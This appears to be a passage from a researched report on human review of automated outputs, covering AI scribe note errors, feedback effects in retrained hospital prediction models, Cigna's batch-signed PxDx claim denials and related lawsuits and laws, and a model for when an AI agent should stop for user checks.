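Not every clinic has all these links. *For the record*, which looks mainly at dentistry, lists suggested procedure codes as a current feature of scribes and automatic claim forms as a possible future one. With many dental products, someone still has to copy the note into the record by hand.

Some scribes also prepare orders. If the doctor says "let's check your blood count", the software drafts the order and queues it, and nothing goes to the laboratory until the doctor signs. The queued order is an advisory output, and the signature is a confirmation step. This step has a better chance than most of catching errors, since the doctor has just spoken the order and can check the queued version against a fresh memory.

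The queue can still mislead in two ways. Doctors think aloud, and the software may queue a test that the doctor mentioned and then decided against. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, found a similar error in the notes of two products, which recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. The software can also miss an order, such as a blood count, and the test won't be done if the doctor signs everything in the queue without noticing the omission.

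Evidence on how well doctors check these queues is scarce. The closest evidence comes from *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, which examined edits to the drafts from 200 visits. Clinicians changed text about orders most often (40.0%), followed by symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), and changed style far less often (7.2%). An edited visit note is therefore probably better evidence that somebody checked the facts than an edited inbox draft, where the changes seemed to be largely a matter of taste.

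### What physicians found in their drafts

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of their own drafts and found an omission in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and real content from the visit that was inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3% (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*).

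The physicians thought that 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the physician had not proposed. A milder error was listing a spouse's anxiety medication in the patient's note.

If the same rate held for the whole pilot, about 400 drafts contained a potentially serious error. But the physicians could only report errors they noticed, so the true number may be higher, and the ratings don't show what share of errors the physicians caught.

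The scribe's vendor also supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) untouched. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so even careful readers could have left many more notes untouched. Taylor and colleagues had not yet compared the edits with the ratings, so nobody knows whether physicians edited the drafts that needed it.

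British doctors describe something similar. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI scribe. More than half of the users rated the notes as better than standard documentation, but 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes, and 14% considered the errors significant to critical. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. Doctors who corrected so little may have a reliable scribe or may not be checking the notes, and a survey can't show which. The users were also early adopters, who may judge the technology generously.

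Error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. *One note in three* is an audit of 565 notes from 142 consultations, some of them scripted. AI models proposed 13,678 possible errors. Two other models then tried to refute each one that passed a filter for importance, and 618 survived. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure. The audit has links to Composo, a company that evaluates AI output and so has some interest in finding errors, but a range that wide is a good reason to distrust any single rate, including a vendor's.

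### Who removed the errors

*For the record* credits human review with reducing the share of notes containing clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that physicians in Boston and Colorado dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software, not an AI scribe, transcribed the dictation. A professional medical transcriptionist then corrected the text before the physician reviewed and signed it.

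| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition alone | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed about 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the physicians removed about half of what was left. Some physicians seem to have hardly looked at the notes before signing them. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a conspicuous blank for the physician to fill in. These blanks remained in 16 signed notes, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant.

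A clinic with an AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist, so the physician reviews the draft alone. Physicians in that position may catch more than half the errors, because the ones they missed in 2016 had already got past a professional and were probably harder to spot than average. Raw speech recognition also produces obvious errors, such as "cereal" for "serial", but a language model writes fluently, so its wrong sentences look much like its correct ones.

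*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians put more effort into correcting notes that involved harder diagnostic reasoning and faced closer scrutiny from billing staff and lawyers. Some used the scribe only for sections where they considered it reliable. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but a patient's history can matter a great deal to the next doctor even when billing staff have no reason to check it.

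Still, the effort clinicians put into correcting notes does not show how many of the errors they catch. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of scribes in use have measured documentation time and clinicians' workload, but not whether clinicians catch the errors. Clinicians may also have less time for checking in future. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente who has to correct his scribe's notes, told HealthDay (2026) that he worries managers will count on the time savings and schedule more patients.

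### Why omissions are hard to see

An omission from a note, like one from a drafted reply, gives the doctor no false statement to correct. To notice that the draft leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the doctor has to recall the visit unaided and then check the draft for each thing that mattered. Most of the scribe users in the British survey saw more than 25 patients a day, so this would be hard to do by evening.

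A note is also supposed to leave some things out, such as small talk, so the doctor can't treat every omission as a mistake and has to judge which ones matter.

Doctors who write their own notes first recall the visit. In *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue that writing a note is part of clinical reasoning, because the doctor decides what is important and tests ideas while summarising. A doctor who is given a finished AI draft can skip this recall and reasoning without noticing. Jotting down the main points before opening the draft would restore some of it.

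Omissions are common in AI-written visit notes, and major omissions may outnumber major inventions because a transcript is much longer than a note. *For the record* reports that 3.45% of transcript sentences were omitted and 1.47% of note sentences were invented. Assessors classed 44% of the inventions as major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. With 200 sentences in the transcript and 40 in the note (plausible lengths assumed for illustration), a visit would produce about seven omissions, one of them major, and a major invention only about once in four visits.

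The physicians in the California pilot noticed omissions in fewer than one draft in five. Different definitions must explain part of the gap, but physicians probably also missed some omissions. Omissions do not seem specific to one product, since *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found them in all six scribes it compared.

Software also has difficulty noticing what a note leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the audit of three scribes, tested language models that compare a note with the transcript and flag problems. The models performed close to chance on omissions. The paper's hypothesis is that "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check. If that is right, specific questions should work better, for people as well as models. For example, "Does the note mention every symptom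 the patient raised?" at least directs the reader to what was said during the visit.

Official guidance mostly leaves checking these notes to the clinician. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of guidance on AI scribes, found that the documents agree most clearly that verification is the main safeguard but differ on what it should detect. One document requires clinicians to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete". Completeness is by far the hardest of these to confirm by reading a draft.

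### Mistakes the doctor could not hear

In the cases so far, the doctor knew what the patient said, but a doctor working through an interpreter may not. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) wrote five scenarios in English and Spanish in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate errors in total. Medical students acted out the scenarios, and the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes. One scribe carried 11 of the errors (55%) into its note and the other carried 12 (60%).

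The two scribes carried over far more errors when the interpreter misreported the patient (8 and 10 of 10) than when the interpreter misreported the clinician (3 and 2 of 10). In one scenario, a parent mentioned in Spanish that a child wheezed, but the interpreter left it out. One scribe recorded the wheezing anyway, presumably from the Spanish, and the other did not.

The study did not compare these rates with those of doctors writing their own notes. A doctor who speaks no Spanish and types the note unaided would probably repeat all ten errors about the patient, having heard nothing else. The scribe that recovered some of the Spanish may therefore have done better than a doctor would. But the recovered details complicate review, because the doctor never heard about any wheezing and might reasonably delete the word as an invention.

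Some notes were more accurate than what the patient was told. In one visit, a clinician advised two tablets of Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four hours. Both scribes wrote six. Rabotin and colleagues count this as an error that did not spread. That is fair for the note, but the record doesn't show that the patient went home with the wrong instruction.

In another visit, the clinician asked about black or bloody stools, but the interpreter asked only about blood. The patient answered no, and both scribes recorded that the patient denied having black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding. The clinician had asked about black stools and heard a no, so they would have approved the sentence even after a careful review. Rabotin and colleagues admit that it is debatable whether such cases count as carrying an error over. Without them, the rates fall to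 45% and 55%.

The study is small and used versions of the scribes from August 2025. No clinician reviewed the notes, so it shows errors in drafts, not in signed records. However, more than 26 million people in the United States prefer a language other than English. Among the British scribe users, 31% said that errors were more common in consultations with patients whose first language was not English.

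### Following an error after the signature

Nearly all of this research examines the draft note. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should measure safety after signing, because other people and systems then reuse the note. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro had called scribes a gateway technology, meaning that scribes determine what information other systems, including other AI tools, receive. Sorin and Klang conclude from this that studies should follow an error from the visit into the signed note, and from there into referrals, orders, registries and AI summaries. At each reuse, researchers should check whether the information was complete and correct, whether anybody corrected it, and whether it affected care.

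They predict that if a draft note omits breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it, and that if a dose is wrong, the next medication list may repeat it. The two scribe studies they cite are about the quality of notes, not what happened to the errors later.

One of these is the California pilot. The other compared notes from 11 AI scribes with human-written notes for five simulated primary care visits, to help plan a possible pilot in the Veterans Health Administration. The human notes scored higher for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. HealthDay reports that the researchers were particularly concerned about omissions, and that they withheld the vendors' names for "contractual reasons", so a hospital can't use the results to choose a product.

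This conflicts with other studies covered by *For the record*, in which AI notes scored well for thoroughness and organisation and reviewers often preferred them. Human notes written in a simulation may also be better than those a doctor writes with a full waiting room. In one nursing study, half of the patient problems that came up in conversation never reached the record, so the notes that AI scribes would replace can have large gaps too.

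The evidence that errors propagate gets weaker with each step. The interpreter study shows that errors get from speech into drafts. Zhou and colleagues show that some errors survive a physician's signature, although they studied dictated notes. For the next step, from one note to another, Sorin and Klang point to copying and pasting, which already spreads errors through records. But when Zhou and colleagues checked whether words missing from signed notes had affected later documents, they found no evidence that they had. They checked a handful of blanks in notes from 2016, so this is only mildly reassuring. Nobody seems to have traced a scribe's error through a billing code, a risk score or a suggested order to a patient's treatment.

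The lack of cases could mean either that such errors are rare or that nobody can see them. A later reader of the imagined patient's record has no reason to suspect the diabetes entry. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that two of the three audited scribes documented physical examinations in notes for telephone consultations. The doctor on the phone knew that no examination had happened, but a specialist reading the signed note a year later would assume the findings came from an actual examination.

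In the hospitals that Zhou and colleagues examined, half of the notes waited about a day or longer for a signature, and one waited 146 days. Other users of the record could read the notes in the meantime, so signing is not a reliable starting point for a study.

### When acting on a warning changes the data

Records can also mislead software even when every entry is true. Suppose 40 of every 100 intensive care patients with a certain pattern of blood results die. A model trained on these records warns doctors, who treat such patients early, and now only 15 of every 100 die. The hospital then retrains the model on its latest records. The new version assigns the pattern a 15% risk and gives fewer warnings. If doctors respond by treating these patients later, deaths rise again. Reviewing the notes more carefully would not prevent this, because the notes contain no mistakes.

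Akhil Vaid of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and his colleagues simulated this in 2023 with data from 130,000 critical care admissions at two hospital systems in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed a model's warnings and how well the resulting treatment worked. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the losses in three scenarios.

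| What the hospital does | Loss |
|---|---|
| Uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then builds a new model to predict death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. The researchers held sensitivity, the share of deaths that the model predicts, at 90%, so the damage from retraining showed up as extra false alarms. For example, a model with 80% specificity raises 180 false alarms among 900 patients who will survive. If its specificity falls by a quarter, to 60%, it raises 360. Doctors then have more reason to ignore it, as they do with drug alerts.

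The second scenario is the most troubling for a hospital that runs several models, because the model that predicts death performs worse even though nobody has used it. Doctors who prevent kidney injury also prevent some of the deaths that would have followed, so the records understate how dangerous the early signs are. When both models run at once, treatment prompted by one changes the patient's condition after the other has made its prediction. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* suggests gathering fresh data before each prediction, but says this can be expensive or impractical.

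The study used real admissions but simulated the models' influence on doctors. It shows that this propagation can do serious damage under its assumptions, but not that it has done so in a particular hospital. Models have failed in hospitals when their data changed for other reasons. ACP Internist mentions a hospital that temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19.

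Retraining can also help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* used data from 2018 to 2023 to test a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The original model was right 83.0% of the time on average, and a version retrained every six months was right 85.9% of the time. Emergency departments changed during those years for reasons unrelated to the model, and retraining adjusted the model to those changes. In Vaid's simulation, the model itself had caused the change, so retraining built the benefit of its own warnings into the model as if it were a fact about the disease.

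Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) concerns forecasts that come true because people act on them. If a model predicts that a patient will die even with treatment, and doctors withhold treatment for that reason, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct in the record. An audit that compared predictions with outcomes would not reveal the problem.

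*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) deals with models that rely on another part of the record, the traces of clinicians' own judgement. For instance, a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, and a model can learn to predict sepsis from the order. Its warning then adds little, because the doctor already suspected sepsis. If an AI scribe queued such tests by default and doctors signed them out of habit, an order would no longer be a sign that a doctor had suspected anything. Nobody has shown this happening, but it would link the two kinds of propagation, since another model would use the hastily signed order as evidence.

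### Marking what came from a model

Vaid recommended that health systems promptly start tracking which patients a model's predictions have affected. The equivalent for notes would be to record whether the scribe wrote each sentence, the doctor typed it or somebody copied it from an older note, and to link the sentence to the relevant part of the transcript. The imagined patient's next doctor could then click on "diabetes" and read the remark about her sister.

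Knowing that a sentence came from the scribe isn't enough to tell whether the doctor reviewed it, though. If it reaches the record unchanged, the doctor may have checked it and agreed, or may never have read it. A clinic could ask doctors for a separate confirmation whenever a draft adds a new diagnosis, drug or allergy, since other systems rely on those most. That would have given the doctor a reason to stop at "diabetes" in a note about a knee. If there were too many of these prompts, doctors would presumably click through them as they do with drug alerts.

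Marking also can't flag an omission, because there is no sentence to label. Labels may be lost when a note is reused, since a billing code or a risk score may have no field for them. The link to the transcript works only while the transcript exists, and *For the record* notes that guidance from England's National Health Service recommends deleting recordings automatically where appropriate. There are good privacy reasons to delete them, but doing so removes the only independent evidence of what the patient said.

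To retrain a predictive model, a hospital needs to know more than which patients a warning affected. If it left those patients out, it would exclude many of its sickest, and the model would have the least data on the people it is supposed to identify. Including them requires an estimate of what would have happened without the warning, which charts don't record. The hospital could get that estimate by withholding warnings for some patients at random, but it would have to justify doing so even when the model predicted that a patient would die.

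## Insurance denials signed in batches

After a medical visit, the clinic bills the patient's insurer using codes for the diagnosis and for the tests and treatments. The insurer can use the codes alone to decide whether to pay, without opening the doctor's notes. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, was refusing some bills this way. Software picked out the bills, and doctors employed by Cigna signed the refusals in batches.

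Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It is more than a decade old and follows fixed rules, so it isn't AI in the current sense, but it has the same parts as the newer pipelines. The software's flag is an advisory output, and the doctor's signature is the confirmation step.

### From a mismatched code to a signed refusal

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who advised insurers on saving money, led the team that built PxDx, Cigna's claim-checking software. The team listed the diagnoses that justify each of a set of tests and procedures. When a bill arrives, the software compares the bill's codes with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the software marks the bill for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the insurer. The medical director signs, and the patient gets a letter stating that the test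 was not medically necessary.

Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors saw no patient records. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said 50 claims took 10 seconds. Muney also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims.

Having a nurse screen a claim and a doctor review it before refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for cheap tests. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. For claims like these, PxDx replaced automatic payment rather than careful review by a doctor, because refusing them with only a signature was cheap enough to be worthwhile.

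### What 1.2 seconds allows

According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, there were over 300,000 PxDx refusals in two months of 2022, with an average of 1.2 seconds spent on each. That rate, 3,000 claims an hour, leaves too little time to open a patient's file.

The average could hide a few careful reviews, but not many. At this rate, a doctor has 20 minutes for 1,000 claims, so spending ten minutes on each of two files would leave no time for the other 998.

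At the average speed, the 300,000 refusals would have taken doctors about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, and Cigna would have needed about 150 full-time doctors for those two months. Muney likewise said that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

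### What Cigna says the doctors do

Cigna disputes much of this. According to The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna Healthcare (2023) puts the refusals at less than 1% of all its claims. Cigna also stresses that PxDx is used to decide payment, not care, because the patient has already had the treatment. Clinics in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused claim, and they can resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna says that any savings go to its clients and that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

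These points limit the harm, but they don't explain much about what the medical directors did before signing. Cigna gives its account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side of a lawsuit summarised its case. Cigna says medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" on the claim before they approved a refusal. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another.

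Even if Cigna's account is right, the doctors were mostly repeating the software's comparison of the procedure and diagnosis code with the coverage policy. Repeating it can reveal a faulty rule or a software bug, but not that a patient needed the test for a reason the diagnosis code left out. The barcode scan at UCSF had the same weakness, since it checked the tablets against the order but didn't check whether the order was right for the boy.

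Neither Cigna nor ProPublica reports how many flagged claims the medical directors decided to pay, which would be the most informative number. If the doctors overturned one flag in twenty, the confirmation step would be changing some outcomes, however fast they worked. A rate near zero would be as ambiguous as a high override rate for drug alerts.

In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Software that checks codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though not one that learns from data. More importantly, Cigna admits in the same document that it has used PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. The lawsuit is about whether the software or a doctor made that determination.

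### Why appeals say little about the first review

If the signatures were a formality, one might expect many refusals to be overturned on appeal. The patient in ProPublica's report, a Maryland physician named Nick van Terheyden, eventually won. A blood test in 2021 confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he had a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

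RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* objects that nobody reported which diagnosis codes the patient's doctor had submitted. The complaint is fair, because if the doctor's office used the wrong code, the software applied its rule correctly and the error was in the bill. Still, a reviewer could have caught an error in either the bill or the software's decision by opening the file, but not by looking at the codes alone.

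Few patients appeal. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Rogin, reporting for PBS, cited federal data showing that patients appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021. The rate is much higher for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled Americans. According to ProPublica, the chair of a House committee wrote to Cigna in May 2023 that members of these plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization (approval before treatment) and won about 80% of those appeals.

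An 80% success rate on appeal is little evidence about the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose patients appeal 20 out of 100 refusals and win 16. The other 80 refusals could all have been right or all have been wrong, so between 16% and 96% of the 100 deserved reversal. If patients appeal only 5 and win 4, the range is 4% to 99%.

People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, a large bill or plenty of patience. The strong cases make the success rate higher than it would be for people who didn't appeal. The person deciding the appeal may also see records that the first reviewer never had. In that case, a reversal shows that the refusal was wrong, but not that the first reviewer overlooked anything in the records they had. When a clinic resubmits a claim with a new code and gets paid, the correction may not count as an appeal.

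The low appeal rate isn't evidence in the insurer's favor either. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that insurers know when "patients will grumble but still write a check". The committee chair's figures are also for refusals before treatment, which patients have a stronger reason to appeal than a bill for a blood test, because giving up means going without care.

### When one signature can cover many claims

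A doctor can reasonably sign denials in batches, approving a rule instead of each case, if the codes contain all the relevant information and somebody checks the results. Chemical peels may qualify, if the policy covers them for a few skin conditions and nothing else about the patient would change the decision. Vitamin D tests are harder to decide this way because, although Cigna lists more than 200 diagnosis codes that justify one, the symptoms that lead a doctor to suspect a deficiency may not match any of them. RACmonitor points out that rules matching diagnoses to procedures govern payment for much of modern medicine, including under Medicare.

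To approve a rule responsibly, the doctor would first test it on old claims with the patients' files open. Once the rule was running, somebody would mix randomly chosen refusals with paid claims, and a reviewer who couldn't tell which were which would judge each one from the full record. If the refusals were wrong too often, the insurer would suspend the rule and pay the people it had affected.

Reviewing a random sample of refusals need not take more time than signing all of them did. Cigna's doctors apparently spent 100 hours on 300,000 refusals, which was enough time to review 600 files at ten minutes each. If those 600 contained no wrong refusals, Cigna could be 95% confident that the overall error rate was below about 0.5%. Up to 1,500 refusals over the two months could still have been wrong.

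However, an overall error rate can hide one bad rule. A sample of 600 files spread evenly over 50 procedures includes only 12 per procedure. Even if all 12 refusals are correct, the error rate for that procedure could be as high as 22%. Lowering that limit to 4% would take about a year of sampling. A sensible insurer would most closely check the newest rules and those where a patient's circumstances matter most.

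Cigna didn't mention sampling of this kind in either of its public statements. Signing each batch adds very little to a tested rule and can't replace testing.

### When the policy promises a doctor

If a policy states that a doctor will decide whether each treatment is necessary, an insurer that lets a rule decide instead breaks that promise, even if testing shows the rule is always right. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 on roughly this basis, and in 2025 the court ruled on which of their claims could go ahead.

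On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) therefore repeats the 1.2-second figure as an allegation and doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because medical directors approved the refusals. Judge Dale Drozd held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the policy's plain language. He reached a similar conclusion about a California law that allows only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that, on the facts alleged, a doctor with 1.2 seconds per request could not even oversee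 the algorithm.

Cigna won other parts of the ruling. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the policy terms that entitled them to payment, but he allowed them to amend it. He also found, on the evidence before him, that PxDx had never processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to contradict her. Patients can evidently have trouble telling which process refused a claim.

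| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Did PxDx process the claims of three of the original plaintiffs? | The court found that it did not |
| Can a doctor's click satisfy a policy that promises a medical director's decision? | Not if the algorithm makes the decision, the court held |
| Did Cigna's doctors spend 1.2 seconds per claim? | Alleged, and Cigna denies it |
| Did Cigna break its policies or California law? | Undecided |

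The case has since moved slowly. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed in August 2026, lists only two remaining plaintiffs. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the deposition of its last corporate witness was scheduled for mid-October. Both sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask the court for permission to represent a class of patients. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. The lawyers are sharing evidence with a similar case in Connecticut, so details of how the doctors actually worked may become public in either case.

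### What newer rules require of the reviewer

The passage of California law that the judge applied in the Cigna case specifies who may refuse care but not what that person must look at. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must decide, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and their individual circumstances. The law covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system is not an algorithm.

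Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial made on grounds of medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. If PxDx worked as ProPublica described, it would meet none of these requirements.

Medicare's WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, uses technology companies to screen requests for certain services that Medicare considers prone to waste. Software can help assess a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse it. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, so the clinician who is supposed to check the software works for a business that earns more when care doesn't go ahead.

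| Rule | What the person must do | Evidence | Independence | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1120 (California) | Decide whether care is medically necessary | Clinician's recommendation, patient's history and circumstances | Software may not make the refusal | None |
| HB 2175 (Arizona) | Review each refusal individually | Not listed | Own medical judgement, not solely another's recommendation | None |
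| WISeR (Medicare) | Make the final decision to refuse | Medicare's coverage criteria | A licensed clinician, but the employer shares in the savings | None |

All three require more than a signature, but an insurer could formally comply with any of them while its doctors clicked through claims one at a time. California's list of evidence is probably the easiest to enforce, because an insurer's computers can record whether anyone opened the patient's history. Proving that a doctor failed to exercise independent judgement is much harder, since a doctor who always agrees with the software may simply have good software. A minimum review time would be easy to measure, but doctors could easily wait until it had passed, and approval time is at best a rough guide to attention.

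None of these rules requires reviewers to form a view before seeing the software's recommendation, or insurers to test how many wrong refusals their reviewers catch. State insurance laws also generally don't bind employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. The federal Department of Labor regulates these employers' health plans, so a worker in Phoenix or Los Angeles may have a Cigna card but not be protected by the new state rules.

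## When an AI agent should stop and ask

Cigna's software always stops just before a refusal, but with an AI agent, somebody has to choose the stopping points. An agent that books a trip may take 30 steps, from picking the dates to paying for the hotel, and any of them can go wrong. It can ask the user to confirm every step, which uses up much of the time it was meant to save. It can ask only at the end, but by then a wrong date in the second step may have spoiled every later booking. It can also stop to ask at a few points along the way.

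Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a way to calculate when an agent should stop for the user to check its work. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents for five tasks, such as filling an online cart with pizza ingredients and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One participant said of checking everything, "I'd rather do it myself". One agent let users take control at any moment, but six participants said such control still left them unsure when to look.

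When a result was wrong, most participants went through the same four stages. They compared the final screenshot with what they had asked for (confirmation), read the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction), and waited while it repeated everything from that step on (redo). The model assigns a time to each stage and searches for the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

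### The model

In the model, a task is a sequence of *N* steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, which can vary by step. After each step, the work so far is either correct or incorrect. Once a step fails, the work stays incorrect until somebody fixes it, because later steps build on the mistake. The agent can't tell whether the work is correct until the user checks it. After each step, the agent can either run the next one or ask the user to verify the work, and it always asks after the last step.

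Confirming the agent's work at a checkpoint takes the user time *c*. If the work is wrong, the user goes back to the last verified step and searches forward for the error, which takes time *s* per step. Explaining the correction takes *f*, and redoing each step takes the agent *r*.

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next checkpoint is at step *j*. The expected time to finish the task starts with one confirmation. If all the steps in between were right, the time left from *j* comes on top. If not, the user has to find the first error, correct it, wait for the agent to redo the work up to *j*, and then finish the task from the last good step. The model averages over every place *m* where the first error could be:

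*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *p*^(*j* − *i*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *p*^(*m* − *i* − 1) × (1 − *p*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *s* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *r* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum runs from *m* = *i* + 1 to *m* = *j*. *V*(*i*) is the expected time left under the best schedule, so it equals the smallest *T*(*i*, *j*) over all possible next checkpoints *j*.

The value of *V* for each step depends on its values for later steps. At first, the only known value is *V*(*N*), which is zero because the task is finished. The system therefore starts at the last step and works backwards, storing the best next checkpoint for each step. If a correction changes the agent's plan, the system solves the problem again for the remaining steps.

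### A task with two steps

An example task has two steps, every cost is 1, and the agent gets each step right 90% of the time. We leave out correction time, which doesn't change the best schedule because the user has to correct every error no matter when they find it.

Working backwards, suppose the user has already verified step 1. The remaining time is one confirmation plus a 10% chance of having to inspect step 2, redo it and check again:

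*V*(1) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *V*(1)), so *V*(1) = 1.33.

Now go back to the start. If the agent asks only at the end, there is a 10% chance that step 1 was wrong, in which case the user inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the whole task is again unverified. There is a 9% chance that only step 2 was wrong, which means inspecting two steps and redoing one:

*T* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + *T*) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33), so *T* = 1.88.

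If the agent asks after each step, and keeps to that schedule after an error, the sum is

*T* = 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *T*), so *T* = 2.67.

The second confirmation costs more than it saves. With a worse agent the order reverses.

| Chance that each step is right | Ask only at the end | Ask after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.08 | 2.06 |
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 62% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8.0 |

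A two-step task needs two checks only if the agent is quite unreliable. But errors add up over longer tasks, so an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error in only 35% of attempts.

The formula assumes that a step is as likely to fail after the user's correction as before it. That seems too pessimistic when the user has just explained what went wrong, but the system can raise that step's probability of success and recalculate.

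### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. They used simulated agents with timing and mistakes fixed in advance, and based the mistakes on real agents' failures. Participants supervised a shopping task with 8 steps, an image-editing task with 12 and a cooking game with 16. Participants did each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checkpoints and once with only a final check.

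Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checkpoints. The average time per task fell 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Participants spent more time confirming but less time searching for errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work.

Intermediate checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the agent erred early and by about 2% when it erred in the middle. When it erred late, they added 4.5% because the early checks had found nothing.

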